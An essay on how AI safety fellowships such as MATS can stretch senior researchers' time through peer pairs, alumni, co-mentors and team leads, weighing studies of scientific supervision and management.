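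Another study would take much less work and need no comparison group. Managers could keep a short record of the research advice they give, and each mentor could review ten randomly chosen entries a month, marking those the manager should have referred to the mentor. At three minutes an entry, this would take each mentor half an hour a month. Forty mentors would review about 900 entries in a ten-week round, enough to distinguish a miss rate of 5% from one of 8%, the rate at which mistakes cancelled the whole saving in the worked example. Managers might be more careful than usual if they knew about the reviews, and the record would leave out problems that neither they nor the trainee had noticed. To find some of those problems, the mentor could also check the data behind one of the ten entries.

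## Peer mentoring, and whether trainees still need the senior researcher

Programmes have to find and pay research managers, but every cohort already contains dozens of trainees who can read a colleague's code or question a graph without taking any senior researcher's time. However, a fellow trainee usually has about as little research taste as the person asking, so the two may agree on a wrong answer.

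### Two trainees to a meeting

Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that works on interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models, leaves much of the early supervision to peers. In winter 2023-24, according to Rocket and colleagues, Nanda admitted 30 people to a remote training phase of about a month. For three weeks they watched Nanda do research live, attended lectures, discussed papers in groups and did a lot of pair programming. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs. Nanda chose ten of them for the main phase, mostly based on the sprint, and the pairs who got in continued their sprint projects.

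The training phase has since become slightly larger and more selective. Nanda (2025), in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, planned for about 32 people in the training phase and eight in the main phase. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave the same numbers for the following summer. Nanda warned applicants that "there's one of me and 30+ of you", so they have to decide for themselves how to spend their time.

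In the main phase, Nanda meets each of four pairs for an hour and a half a week. That takes six hours for eight trainees, plus time for messages. The mentor in the earlier worked example also had six hours a week, enough for three trainees at two hours each. Meeting all eight of Nanda's trainees individually for an hour and a half would take 12 hours, so pairing halves the meeting time without shortening anyone's meeting.

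Partners can also settle questions between meetings. If one can't get a model to load, the other may have fixed the same problem last week. A partner has more reason than a manager to object to a doubtful experiment, because the partner's name will also be on the paper. However, partners tend to share assumptions. Two trainees who spent weeks writing 400 test tasks together may both have stopped noticing that names like "John Doe" and "Example Corp" make the tasks unrealistic. Someone from another pair, seeing the tasks for the first time, would have a better chance of noticing the problem.

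The arrangement also depends on how trainees are selected. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem before Nanda admits them to the training phase, and the sprint then eliminates three-quarters of those admitted. Any pair that reaches the main phase has already done two weeks of research with little supervision. Five of Nanda's eight trainees in the eighth MATS round had minimal experience in interpretability, but the trainees who got through were unusually good at working independently. Their success is therefore weak evidence that other trainees could manage with as little senior time.

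Some people who don't get through still use senior researchers' time. In the same round, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Nanda says the median participant rates the training phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, so the time doesn't seem wasted.

Peers could be less useful in the training phase, when trainees are competing with each other for places. Nanda finds that trainees are generally nice and cooperative, partly because they need to form teams, but that knowing their chances makes some of them very stressed. A trainee may happily help their partner but still be reluctant to show a half-finished idea to the other 30 trainees.

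### Alumni and co-mentors

Former trainees know more than current ones, and their time is easier to get than a senior researcher's. MATS has used them to grade research plans, and in winter 2023-24 several helped lead weekly discussions of AI safety strategy. About 57% of trainees would have preferred fewer discussions, and many wanted stronger facilitation. Part of the problem was that reading and attending took around half a day a week, which trainees struggled to spare as deadlines approached.

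Alumni seem more useful in fields where they have done research. Arthur Conmy, a former trainee of Nanda's, now leads a team under him at Google DeepMind. Conmy also mentors for MATS and interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in winter 2023-24, later published a paper as a mentor for LASR, another fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has been both a trainee and a mentor at MATS.

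These three are no longer peers of the trainees they supervise. Programmes hope that trainees will eventually become mentors, as these three have. How soon this makes up for the senior time spent on extra trainees depends on how many of them become mentors. Conmy and Bloom are two of the roughly 60 people Nanda has worked with, or one in thirty. The true share is probably higher, but Nanda's trainees are also selected more strictly than most.

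A trainee with several advisers can get conflicting advice and follow whichever adviser they like best. The largest group of mentors at MATS, which includes researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, deals with this by giving every project a primary mentor, who is the main decision-maker on key milestones. Co-mentors attend meetings as needed. Trainees who meet daily without their mentors therefore still know who decides whether to change course.

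### How trainees rate their peers

In winter 2023-24, 38% of MATS trainees called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the others named their peers. If both figures refer to the 61 people who answered the question, about 23 chose mentorship and 19 chose peers. Another 15 didn't name a most valuable part.

An earlier group of trainees rated peers even more highly. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) answered. 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or contributed a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, a difference of about seven people.

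Neither survey shows that peers can replace mentors. Trainees may value their peers as friends, future colleagues or co-founders and still bring every difficult question to their mentor. In winter 2023-24, the median trainee found five potential collaborators during the programme. The mentors whom alumni found less valuable generally had very limited time, so their trainees may have turned to one another instead and valued their peers more as a result.

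### Postdocs and doctoral students

Evidence from biology is better because researchers there have measured trainees' skills instead of asking about satisfaction. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, recruited 336 students who started doctorates at 53 US universities in 2014. Each year, the students submitted a piece of scientific writing that nobody else had edited, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal. Two raters who didn't know whose work it was scored it on 12 skills, including experimental design, the use of controls, data analysis, and identifying alternative explanations.

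In the second year, students also reported who in their laboratory took part in each of ten activities, such as lab discussions, designing experiments and interpreting data. Feldon and colleagues then checked whether these reports predicted how the students' skills developed. They sorted students into low, medium and high skill groups each year, and counted moving up or staying in the top group as a positive transition. They also identified students whose skills grew steadily over all four years. The analysis covered 297 students.

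| Who took part, and in what | Student outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior students, using research literature | Positive transition, year 2 to 3 | 3.85 | 1.07 to 13.89 |
| Senior students, lab discussions | Positive transition, year 3 to 4 | 4.50 | 1.39 to 14.58 |
| Postdocs, lab discussions | Positive transition, year 3 to 4 | 5.14 | 1.69 to 15.60 |
| Postdocs, lab discussions | Steady growth over four years | 4.20 | 1.59 to 11.10 |

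The actions of the principal investigator (the professor who heads the laboratory) did not predict any of these outcomes. Feldon and colleagues conclude that having professors guide postdocs, who in turn guide students, develops skills better than the traditional model of one professor teaching one apprentice. If they are right, trainees might lose very little when senior researchers delegate supervision.

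The effects are smaller than Feldon and colleagues suggest when they write that students with active postdocs or senior students were over four times as likely to improve. Their figures are odds ratios, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25, and multiplying these by 4.2 gives 1.05, which is a 51% chance, or about 2.6 times the original. These figures are realistic for steady growth, since about 35% of all the students achieved it, roughly what one would expect if half of them had active postdocs. With the same 20% starting point, the interval in the table puts the chance with active postdocs between 28% and 74%.

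Only 7% of students made a positive transition from the third year to the fourth, and for outcomes this rare, odds ratios are close to multiples of probability. But 7% of 297 is about 21 students, so the two largest ratios depend on very few people. Up to 57% of the scores were also missing by the fourth year.

Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors against each of three outcomes. If none of them mattered, 234 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 12 false positives. They corrected for this, so chance is a less likely explanation for the results that survived. But significant results from many tests on a small sample still tend to exaggerate the true effects.

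The study is also correlational, and laboratories where postdocs speak up may differ in other ways, such as having more money or attracting better students. The result does not seem to come simply from better laboratories having postdocs, because the presence of postdocs predicted nothing. Their participation in discussions did matter, but that could still reflect the professor, who usually hires the postdocs and decides whether meetings are places where people talk. A professor who does this well would help students a great deal through the postdocs, even if the professor's own activities predicted nothing.

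Another reason for caution about the result for professors is that presumably nearly all of them take part in lab discussions, and a statistical analysis can't detect the effect of something that hardly varies. The survey also asked about the quality of students' dealings with faculty, including whether students could depend on faculty for good academic advice. The answers didn't predict growth either, but the questions concerned the faculty as a whole, not each student's own professor. And because every student had a professor, the results don't show what would happen to students who had only a postdoc.

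The people who helped were also a few years ahead of the students. Postdocs have doctorates and have often published several papers, and the survey put them in the same category as staff research scientists. In a fellowship, the nearest equivalents to postdocs are experienced co-mentors, while senior doctoral students are more like alumni. How much students talked to their peers, whether socially or about their field, didn't predict growth. The study therefore supports guidance from more experienced people much more than guidance from fellow trainees.

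The help postdocs gave students looks a lot like supervision. About half of the 82 students interviewed described postdocs as valued mentors and instructors. They most often mentioned hands-on teaching in the laboratory, followed closely by professional and academic feedback. The 12 skills include several that require expertise, such as spotting alternative explanations, so postdocs may help with more than routine technique. However, the scoring didn't cover whether a question was worth asking, so a student could score well with a careful study of something unimportant.

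### Students who never speak to the professor

Studies of undergraduates come closer to testing what happens when the senior researcher is absent. Undergraduates who do research at large universities often work under a graduate student or postdoc, who works under a professor. Aikens, Sadselia and colleagues (2016), in *A Social Capital Perspective on the Mentoring of Undergraduate Life Science Researchers*, call this a mentoring triad. In a closed triad, all three deal with one another directly. In an open triad, the undergraduate has no direct tie to the professor, so any guidance from the professor has to come through the graduate student or postdoc. Students without direct contact with the professor still reported benefits from research, but smaller ones than students with direct contact reported.

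Aikens and colleagues returned to the subject in *Race and Gender Differences in Undergraduate Research Mentoring Structures and Research Outcomes* (2017), which analysed answers from 680 life sciences undergraduates, 237 in open triads and 443 in closed ones. Students in closed triads had a stronger scientific identity, meaning they felt more at home in science and among scientists. They were also more likely to say that the experience had made them want a doctorate. They scored higher on productivity too, on a scale from zero for no output to three for co-authoring a manuscript, with presentations in between.

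A larger survey of more than 1,000 undergraduates, *Direct ties to a faculty mentor related to positive outcomes* (Joshi, Aikens and Dolan, 2019), also included students supervised only by a professor. These students and those in closed triads reported similar levels of scientific identity, productivity and confidence in their ability to do science. Students without direct contact with a professor reported lower levels of all three. Gains in thinking and working like a scientist were higher among students who dealt with both a professor and a junior researcher.

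These results are encouraging for programmes that add a helper and keep the mentor. Students who could still talk to the professor seemed to lose nothing by having someone in between, and they may have learned more. The results are less encouraging for programmes where trainees see only an alumnus or a manager.

In the 2017 analysis, students in closed triads were more interested in a doctorate, but Joshi and colleagues found no relationship between career intentions and type of mentoring. Productivity is an ambiguous measure because professors often decide who presents at a conference and who becomes an author. A student the professor knows might be made an author for work that would have earned another student only an acknowledgment. The other outcomes are self-reported, whereas Feldon and colleagues had independent raters score actual writing.

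### Who gets to talk to the professor

Stronger students may get more contact with professors. A professor who hears that an undergraduate is doing well has a reason to meet them, and a confident student is more likely to ask for a meeting. Aikens and colleagues acknowledge that prior research experience, for example, could lead both to a closed triad and to better outcomes. They surveyed each student only once, so they can't tell whether the closed triad or the better outcomes came first.

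In the 2017 data, 72% of men but only 61% of women were in closed triads. The difference arose partly because women interacted with their professors less often. (Aikens and colleagues describe men as about 1.7 times more likely to be in one, but this is again an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is 1.2.) We can't tell from the survey whether professors sought out men or men sought out professors. If more assertive students both approach professors and rate themselves more highly as scientists, direct contact will appear to help even if it has no effect.

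Nanda's training phase would produce the same illusion. Nanda picks the eight people who did best in the sprint to continue, so they would write better papers than the other 24 even if the weekly meetings were useless.

A fairer comparison would use only those near the cutoff. Nanda describes the assessment of applicants as "super noisy", and if the ranking of sprints is similarly noisy, the people in seventh and eighth place are probably much like those in ninth and tenth. Any later difference between them would then be due mostly to getting into the main phase. But with only four people per round, it would take ten rounds to collect 40. Several of those who narrowly miss out would also get another mentor, or Nanda's help with a paper. The comparison would therefore measure the value of a lot of senior contact over a little, plus the other support that comes with a place in the main phase.

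### The quality of the mentor

If trainees could learn everything from intermediaries, the senior researcher's quality shouldn't matter much. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) tested something close to this by using the Nazi government's expulsion of mathematics professors from German universities after 1933 to estimate how a department's quality affects its doctoral students. Some departments lost many of their best people while others lost few or none, for reasons unrelated to students' ability. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised the chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points.

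This is the strongest evidence that senior people matter, because students hadn't chosen which departments would lose their professors. But Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, so the estimates don't separate the effect of a student's own supervisor from that of the other professors. They also don't show how students would have fared if an excellent professor had stayed but left daily supervision to someone else.

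*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses data on nearly 40,000 scientists to compare people who trained under a future prizewinner, before the prize, with people whose mentors had similar records but never won. The first group were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves or reach similar levels of distinction. The most successful among them worked on original topics instead of following their mentor's. Matching mentors on their records removes some of the selection effect, but talented students may have recognised a mentor's ability before it showed in the mentor's record. A mentor who later becomes famous can also nominate former students for prizes.

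*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience, who each had a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. It measured mentors by how many people they trained per decade. For each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the odds that the researcher would go on to train anyone rose by 8.9%. On average, 40% of the researchers did so, and working under a postdoctoral mentor who trained five more people per decade would raise this to about 50%. The number of people the doctoral mentor trained mattered too, but less.

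Trainees of prolific mentors were more likely to become mentors themselves, even though someone who trains many people presumably has less time for each. The explanation may be delegation, with postdocs and senior students doing much of the teaching in large laboratories, as Feldon and colleagues suggest. Prolific mentors may also attract the best applicants. Liénard and colleagues tested two versions of that explanation, in which successful researchers move either to a more prolific mentor for their postdoc or into a thriving subfield, and neither improved the predictions. These tests don't rule out the simplest version, that prolific mentors have more applicants and choose better ones.

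Researchers also did better when their two mentors worked on different things and their own research drew on both. They had these mentors one after the other, so the result may not apply to mentors who advise a trainee at the same time. If it does, it is a reason to look for co-mentors outside the primary mentor's circle. A trainee whose partner, alumni adviser and mentor all learned interpretability from Nanda may hear much the same opinion from all three.

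### Skills from one person, direction from another

The studies measured different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Feldon and colleagues measured research skills in written work, and found that active postdocs and senior students predicted improvement. The surveys of undergraduates measured confidence, identity and output, which were higher with direct access to a professor. Waldinger, Ma and colleagues, and Liénard and colleagues mostly followed careers, which depend on skill but also on introductions, references and choosing a subject that other people care about. A postdoc can teach someone to design a controlled experiment in a few months, but would find it much harder to give them the career benefits of a professor's reputation.

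One MATS trainee described a similar division of labour. The mentor gave consistently good advice on which directions to pursue, and the trainee thought their research would have been far less valuable without it. The mentor's collaborator taught them a remarkable amount about machine-learning engineering in a short time. Nanda's point that research taste takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use would explain this pattern. A senior researcher can contribute a lot in a short meeting, whereas teaching someone to write reliable code takes many hours and needs a teacher who is available.

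I find this explanation plausible, but there are others. The differences could come from the people studied, since undergraduates may need a professor's encouragement more than doctoral students do. MATS trainees include both. In winter 2023-24, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, while 28% had a doctorate or were working on one. Direct contact may also have little effect and mainly reveal which students were already doing well. Waldinger's results suggest that senior researchers matter at least somewhat, but they aren't evidence against the idea that a good intermediary could pass on most of what those researchers know.

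Programmes can most safely use peers and alumni in addition to regular meetings with the mentor. These meetings need not be long. The students in the 2017 survey interacted with their professors about once a week on average, and most MATS trainees meet their mentors equally often. Nanda's pairs keep this contact while using half the usual mentor time. If a programme let alumni report to the mentor on trainees the mentor never met, it would create open triads. This would save more time, but the trainees would probably leave with weaker references and might be less productive. None of these studies compares an hour a week with half an hour, so they don't show how far a mentor could shorten the meetings.

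## Team leads, and whether a supervisor must be a strong researcher

Fellow trainees and alumni can give advice, but someone else usually decides a project's next step. A team lead shares the technical work and can make that decision, whereas a research manager normally takes it to the mentor.

The boundary is less clear in practice. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes leadership as setting direction and motivating people, and management as making plans, allocating resources and monitoring results. It also mentions the objection that planning and budgeting are often what gets people to work in the same direction. A manager who approves weekly goals has some say in the project's direction, even if the job description excludes it.

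The lead also sees things that never reach a report. In the case of the trainee who wrote 400 test tasks set at "Example Corp", a lead who had written 50 of them, or had read the model's answers while fixing a bug, might well have noticed that the model could recognise a test. However, a lead who had invented the template would be less able than a stranger to see what was wrong with it.

### Three levels of involvement

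Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, describes three levels of involvement by managers at OpenAI. A funder spends about a day reading a proposal, decides whether to support the researcher for the next six months, and then stays out of the work. A manager spends a few hours a month learning in full what each researcher is doing, steers the project lightly and vetoes terrible ideas, but leaves most daily decisions to the researcher. A technical lead supplies almost all of the research taste, while the rest of the team does engineering or tightly defined research tasks.

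| Level | Time per person | What the junior must be able to do | Rough place on MATS's ten-point taste scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 8 hours every six months, or under 20 minutes a week | Find a good direction and know when to leave it | 8 |
| Manager | About 4 hours a month, or 55 minutes a week | Run a project from day to day and tell when it is stuck | 5 |
| Technical lead | About 5 hours a week | Carry out a well-defined task | 1 |

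Gao gives no hours for the technical lead, so the figure in the table assumes that the lead spends half of a 40-hour week directing four people. The positions on the taste scale are also estimates, made by comparing Gao's descriptions with those MATS gives its trainees.

Funding junior researchers takes the least senior time but relies most on their own judgment, because a bad direction can continue for six months before anyone reviews it. The kind of manager Gao describes catches mistakes sooner, but a manager who looks closely at the work once a month would do so only two or three times in a ten-week fellowship. Most newcomers probably need something closer to a technical lead, at least at first.

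The technical lead doesn't have to be a senior researcher. A senior researcher with six hours a week could act as the manager Gao describes for six leads. If each lead directed four juniors, the senior researcher would support the six leads directly and 24 juniors through them, compared with three trainees in the earlier worked example. In theory, this saves far more senior time than research managers or check-ins do.

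But this arrangement requires six people who can run a project with an hour of guidance a week. MATS places the ability to lead a research team at 10, the top of its scale. If that is right, good leads are about as scarce as senior researchers, and the 24 juniors will have to wait for leads. A lead whose senior researcher has already chosen the question and approved the main experiments could presumably do the job at a lower level, perhaps a 6 or 7.

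Gao calls the middle level a "research manager", which is easy to confuse with the fellowship job of the same name. Gao's manager uses their own research taste to guide projects and can stop a bad one. Holmes spent about six and a half hours a month on each MATS trainee, more than Gao's manager would, but mentors still gave most of the guidance on direction. A fellowship therefore can't cite OpenAI as proof that its own research managers will work.

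### How direction gets delegated

According to Gao, OpenAI uses all three levels, most commonly the manager's. High-level research leaders mostly act as funders, moving resources to the parts of the organisation they think matter most. Most researchers have a direction they believe in, work in a team doing something similar, and have a manager who substantially trusts their taste. Gao's own managers were slightly less involved than that. Even juniors are meant to develop their own taste eventually, and not just carry out a manager's ideas.

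Technical leads mostly appear on large projects with a lot to build. Gao rarely saw a very good researcher with many engineers carrying out their ideas. If good judgment is as scarce as employers say, one would expect companies to give their best researchers many helpers. Perhaps capable engineers prefer their own projects, or directing so many people leaves too little time to think. Gao thinks the current mix of arrangements works at least somewhat well but doesn't know whether it is the best one.

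An academic who replied to Gao thought that supervisors at the low and middle levels of academia probably work much like Gao's manager, but are slightly more involved. The academic officially met supervisors about twice a month, but they were around to talk a few times a week. These informal conversations could matter more than the scheduled meetings, because a junior researcher who has to wait two weeks to ask a quick question may act on a guess instead.

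Laboratories can choose leads by watching them work or by looking at their record. When Arthur Conmy became a lead under Neel Nanda, for example, Nanda had already seen how Conmy made decisions as a trainee. When the UK AI Security Institute was hiring a manager for its alignment team, it asked applicants for a strong academic record, including prominent papers. Watching someone work gives better evidence of their judgment, but it favours people who think like the person watching. A publication record shows that someone has taken part in good research, but it may not show who made the good decisions on a paper with eight authors.

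### Technical skill in laboratories

In 1967, Frank Andrews and George Farris published a study comparing the skills of section heads at a NASA research centre with how innovative the scientists in their groups were. Farris (1968), in *The Drunkard's Search in Behavioral Science*, reported that the heads of innovative groups had strong technical skills, moderate skill in human relations and weak administrative skills. Innovation tended to be higher where the head had more technical skill and lower where the head had more administrative skill, while skill in human relations made little difference.

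Andrews and Farris also looked at how much freedom the heads gave their scientists. Under heads skilled in any of the three areas, freedom was unrelated to innovation. Under heads with low skills, groups with more freedom were more innovative. Farris concluded, "if you lack the skills, don't meddle".

Farris (1971), in *Executive Decision Making in Organizations*, added that technical skill alone accounted for innovation at least as well as technical skill combined with other factors. (One sentence there credits human relations with the strong positive relationship, but this looks like a slip, because it contradicts the earlier summary and doesn't fit the rest of the passage.)

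These results raise doubts about hiring research managers for their project management experience, as some fellowships do, because such managers may have almost the opposite profile to the successful section heads. But the results apply more directly to team leads, since the section heads were the scientists' immediate supervisors, whereas a research manager works beside a mentor who can supply the technical skill.

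The main weakness is that Andrews and Farris observed existing groups, and Farris gives only the direction of the relationships, not their size. NASA may have given routine work to heads who were good administrators, and those groups would then have innovated less under anyone. In an experiment by Farris and Francis Lim, leaders who were told that their groups were highly productive supervised less closely and came across as more supportive. Innovative groups may similarly have earned their freedom by innovating, though that would not easily explain why freedom mattered only under the less skilled heads.

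The advice not to meddle also depends on scientists being able to work without guidance. NASA's scientists presumably could, but a trainee in their second week often can't. *Leadership in R&D Organizations*, a textbook chapter, cites research by Pelz and Andrews in which professionals contributed least when they had either too much autonomy or too little. So a manager without technical skill may be right to stay out of a trainee's choice of experiments, but someone else then has to help the trainee choose.

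A much larger survey, *Supervisors in R & D laboratories* (Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso, 2004), found more benefit from administrative skill. Among 2,172 technical professionals, supervisors' technical, people and administrative skills all went with a more stimulating work environment, but technical skill mattered least. People in stimulating environments performed better and were more satisfied. Administrative skill still seemed to hurt performance directly, though less so where the environment was stimulating. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a well-organised supervisor may make a laboratory a better place to work and still hinder a particular project.

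*Does management matter in scientific laboratories?* (Hillen, 2018) surveyed the heads of laboratories at Harvard Medical School. Laboratories with more effective management practices produced research with more citations, especially if the laboratory was younger. This is a good reason to teach researchers to manage, but because all the heads were principal investigators, it doesn't show that a good manager could do the job without a research background.

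A lead who is willing to argue may also be useful. In a laboratory study of group problem solving, Farris found more innovative solutions in groups that rated their leader as more critical, less sensitive and less trusting. Farris thought that such leaders pushed their own solution, the members argued back, and the stalemate forced everyone to look for a new one. This would work only if juniors argue back, and a trainee who needs a reference from the lead may give in instead.

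### Vice-chancellors

The best-known evidence for expert leaders is about university heads, who are much more senior than team leads. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, Goodall (2009) studied 157 heads of 55 British research universities. She compared the citations to their own research, adjusted for discipline, with their universities' later results in the Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of academics graded every department's research.

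The heads of the five universities that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001 had an average citation score of 13.6 at the start of that period. For the five that gained the fewest or lost some, the average was 3.1. In Goodall's regression, a citation score ten points higher in the early 1990s was associated with about 2.4 additional top-rated departments by 2001. The association remained after Goodall controlled for the university's income and initial number of top-rated departments, and for the head's age and discipline.

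The result was not consistent over shorter periods. Universities with more highly cited heads tended to improve more from 1992 to 1996, but the relationship from 1996 to 2001 was not statistically significant. Goodall suggests that a head needs many years to change a university. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the relationship was clearer in the first period, which was a year shorter.

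Universities did not choose these heads at random, either. A university that has decided to invest in research might recruit a distinguished scholar as its head and distinguished professors at the same time. Breakwell and Tytherleigh, in *University leaders and university performance in the United Kingdom*, ask whether universities choose leaders who already match their profile. Goodall checked whether universities with good results in 1992 had more highly cited heads in 2001 and found no significant relationship. This is some evidence against the idea that successful universities simply attract highly cited heads, but it can't rule out that an earlier plan to improve led to both the head's appointment and the results.

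Times Higher Education's *Non-academic v-cs 'oversee biggest improvements in performance'* supports the opposite view. One reader suggested that heads from outside academia have usually held a job at the same level before, while many academics have been promoted from a lower one. If so, the difference in performance may have more to do with experience of running a large organisation than with scholarship.

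Goodall interviewed 26 university heads in Britain and the United States, who argued that a scholar who leads a university has more credibility with academics, understands the core business, sets a higher standard and signals that research matters. University heads don't check anyone's experiments, and the British ones stressed their part in appointments and promotions. This makes them most like Gao's funders, who choose people and then leave them to work. Goodall's results are therefore weak evidence about weekly supervision, but they give a fellowship some reason to have strong researchers select its mentors and trainees.

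Goodall's findings also conflict with an older theory of Floyd Mann's, which Farris describes, that technical skill matters most for managers at the bottom of an organisation and least for those at the top, where administration matters most. If Goodall is right, universities are an exception at the top. Goodall didn't test the lower levels, where team leads work.

### Bosses who could do the job

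*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) studied ordinary workers in many occupations. About 1,600 British workers rated on a four-point scale how true it was that their supervisor could do the worker's job if the worker were away. Those who chose the highest rating were about 0.4 points more satisfied with their jobs, on a seven-point scale, than those who chose the lowest. That difference was almost double the combined effect of being married and working in the public sector.

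The same workers also rated how well their supervisor knew the supervisor's own job. The gap between workers who gave the highest and lowest ratings was much larger for this question, at about 0.9 points. When Artz and colleagues put both questions into one analysis, the effect of having a boss who could do the worker's job fell by more than half, from 0.13 to 0.055 points for each step on the scale. The effect of having a boss who knew the boss's own job hardly changed. Being good at supervising thus seems to have mattered more to these workers than being able to do their job.

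Artz and colleagues followed young workers in the United States over several years and compared the same person under supervisors of different competence. Among people who stayed in the same job and workplace, moving from the least to the most competent supervisor was associated with a rise of about 0.36 points on a four-point scale of job satisfaction. Because the comparison is within one person, the result can't be due to cheerful people liking both their jobs and their bosses, but a temporary good mood could still raise both ratings in the same year.

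For research supervision, the main weakness of this evidence is that it measures satisfaction rather than output. Artz and colleagues cite studies in which happier workers were more productive, but Farris had called it a management myth that satisfaction causes productivity, because studies had found positive, negative and no relationships. The trainee with 400 unrealistic tasks, for example, might have been satisfied. A more useful clue is that workers with competent supervisors were more likely to say they had the chance to do what they did best. A supervisor who understands the work may be better at deciding who should do which part, a decision team leads make every week.

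### Flat and hierarchical teams

Adding leads makes a research group more hierarchical, which could affect the research as well as the time it takes. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, analysed the contributions that authors reported for 89,575 papers. They counted conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing as leading, and tasks such as collecting data and running experiments as support. A paper's L-ratio is the share of its authors who played leading roles, so a paper with five authors and one leader has an L-ratio of 0.2.

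Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate the L-ratio for more than 16 million papers without such reports. Flat teams, which have a high ratio, were more likely to combine ideas in unusual ways, while hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas. Papers from hierarchical teams received more citations in the first ten years, but papers from flat teams received more after twenty years. The pattern held when they followed the same people between teams and controlled for team size.

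The estimates for most papers are rough, since the predicted and reported ratios had a correlation of 0.66. Xu and colleagues also say the direction of causation is unclear. A routine project may need one leader and many helpers, while an unusual new idea may attract several people who want to shape it. Comparing the same person on different teams doesn't solve this, because one person can work on both kinds of project.

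Xu and colleagues measured whether the people doing the work also help to conceive and interpret it, so their results aren't evidence against adding layers of supervision. Suppose a senior researcher directs four juniors who only carry out instructions, which gives an L-ratio of 1/5, or 0.2. Adding a team lead creates another layer, but two of the six authors now lead, so the ratio rises to 0.33 and the team counts as flatter. A research manager who isn't an author doesn't change the ratio.

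This is still a reason to be cautious about technical leads who supply all of their team's research taste. But alignment teams don't always need novelty. If a method for detecting deception works on one model, someone should test it on ten others, and a lead with several helpers may be the best team for that.

### Does a coach have to be able to play?

Despite the evidence that expertise matters, supervisors don't have to be better researchers than the people they supervise, just as a 60-year-old swimming coach doesn't have to keep up with the swimmers. Recognising a good experiment is easier than inventing one, and Gao's managers oversee projects they aren't doing themselves.

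But the coach has to recognise a fault in the swimmer's stroke. Swimmers are also timed, so bad advice tends to show up in their times within weeks. Research usually has no comparable measure, so a trainee can follow bad advice for an entire ten-week project, get a clear result and never discover that the advice was bad.

Suppose a trainee fine-tunes a model and finds that it now refuses 10% of dangerous requests instead of 30%. The trainee concludes that fine-tuning has made the model less cautious. A good coach with no technical background rightly asks what else could explain the change. The trainee can't think of anything, and the coach can't tell that there is another explanation. Someone who had run similar tests might ask to see 20 of the model's answers and find that half are gibberish, which the grading script counted as not refusing.

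The coaching reply therefore holds for accountability, conflict and wellbeing, and for most of planning and career advice. It holds partly for drafts, because a careful reader from another field can spot a claim that the graph doesn't support. To help with designing experiments and interpreting results, a supervisor has to know enough to catch errors the trainee misses, but can know less than the trainee overall. A supervisor who knows little about neural networks but a lot about statistics may catch a mistake that a better machine-learning researcher would make.

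The reply is weakest when it comes to choosing a research problem. The results of that choice may take years to appear, so a supervisor can't easily learn from how earlier advice turned out, and a trainee can't easily tell whether confident advice is good.

Another version of the reply is that the leader doesn't have to be the expert as long as someone on the team is. Sapienza, quoted in Lab Manager's *Building a Dream Team*, says that organisations usually appoint a team leader to link people together, based on project knowledge and interpersonal skills, and that scientific leadership should pass to whoever has the expertise needed at the time. Farris similarly suggested in 1971 that different scientists could help a colleague in different ways, by clarifying a problem, getting an idea a fair hearing, finding technical information or obtaining resources. A manager without research experience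 could obtain resources and make sure a quiet trainee's idea was heard.

This depends on the team having an expert and knowing when to ask them. A company laboratory with 15 scientists probably has one, but two trainees and a research manager may not. That helps explain why several mentors at MATS wanted managers with more research experience.

### What promotion costs

The strongest junior is the obvious choice for team lead, but is also the person whose research the team would miss most. If a lead who is as productive as the others spends half the week directing four of them, each of the four has to get 12.5% more done to make up for the lost research. If the lead is twice as productive, each has to get 25% more done. MATS trainees thought their research managers had helped them do 18% more, which is between those two figures, so a lead might or might not make up for the lost research.

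The senior researcher's time can decide whether a team lead is worthwhile. A mentor who meets five juniors for two hours each spends ten hours a week on them. If one of them becomes the lead, the mentor might spend two hours with the lead and one with the whole team, which saves seven hours. The lead spends 20 hours to save those seven, or just under three for each senior hour saved. This looks better than the five to 11 hours that research managers spent by the earlier estimates. However, the numbers here are assumed, and an hour of a strong junior's research is harder to replace than an hour of a manager's time.

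Promotion also trains the lead. A lead who chooses experiments for a team, defends the choices to a senior researcher and sees how they turn out is practising most of what a senior researcher does. The lead gets this practice only with real authority to decide. A lead who just passes on the mentor's instructions mainly learns to run meetings, and if that lead turns out to prefer research, the team has lost half of a researcher's time for very little benefit.

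Temporary posts would limit that loss. NASA's *Best Practices for Establishing Part-Time/Term-Limited Supervisory Opportunities* grew out of a 2021 study of its scientific workforce, which recommended making junior supervisory roles part-time and limited in length. Several people could gain experience of leading without giving up research, and NASA would have more candidates for senior posts. This recommendation is untested. In an alignment team, a lead could serve for one six-month project and then hand over to someone else. But each new lead would make a beginner's mistakes, and the team would have to adjust to a new style twice a year.

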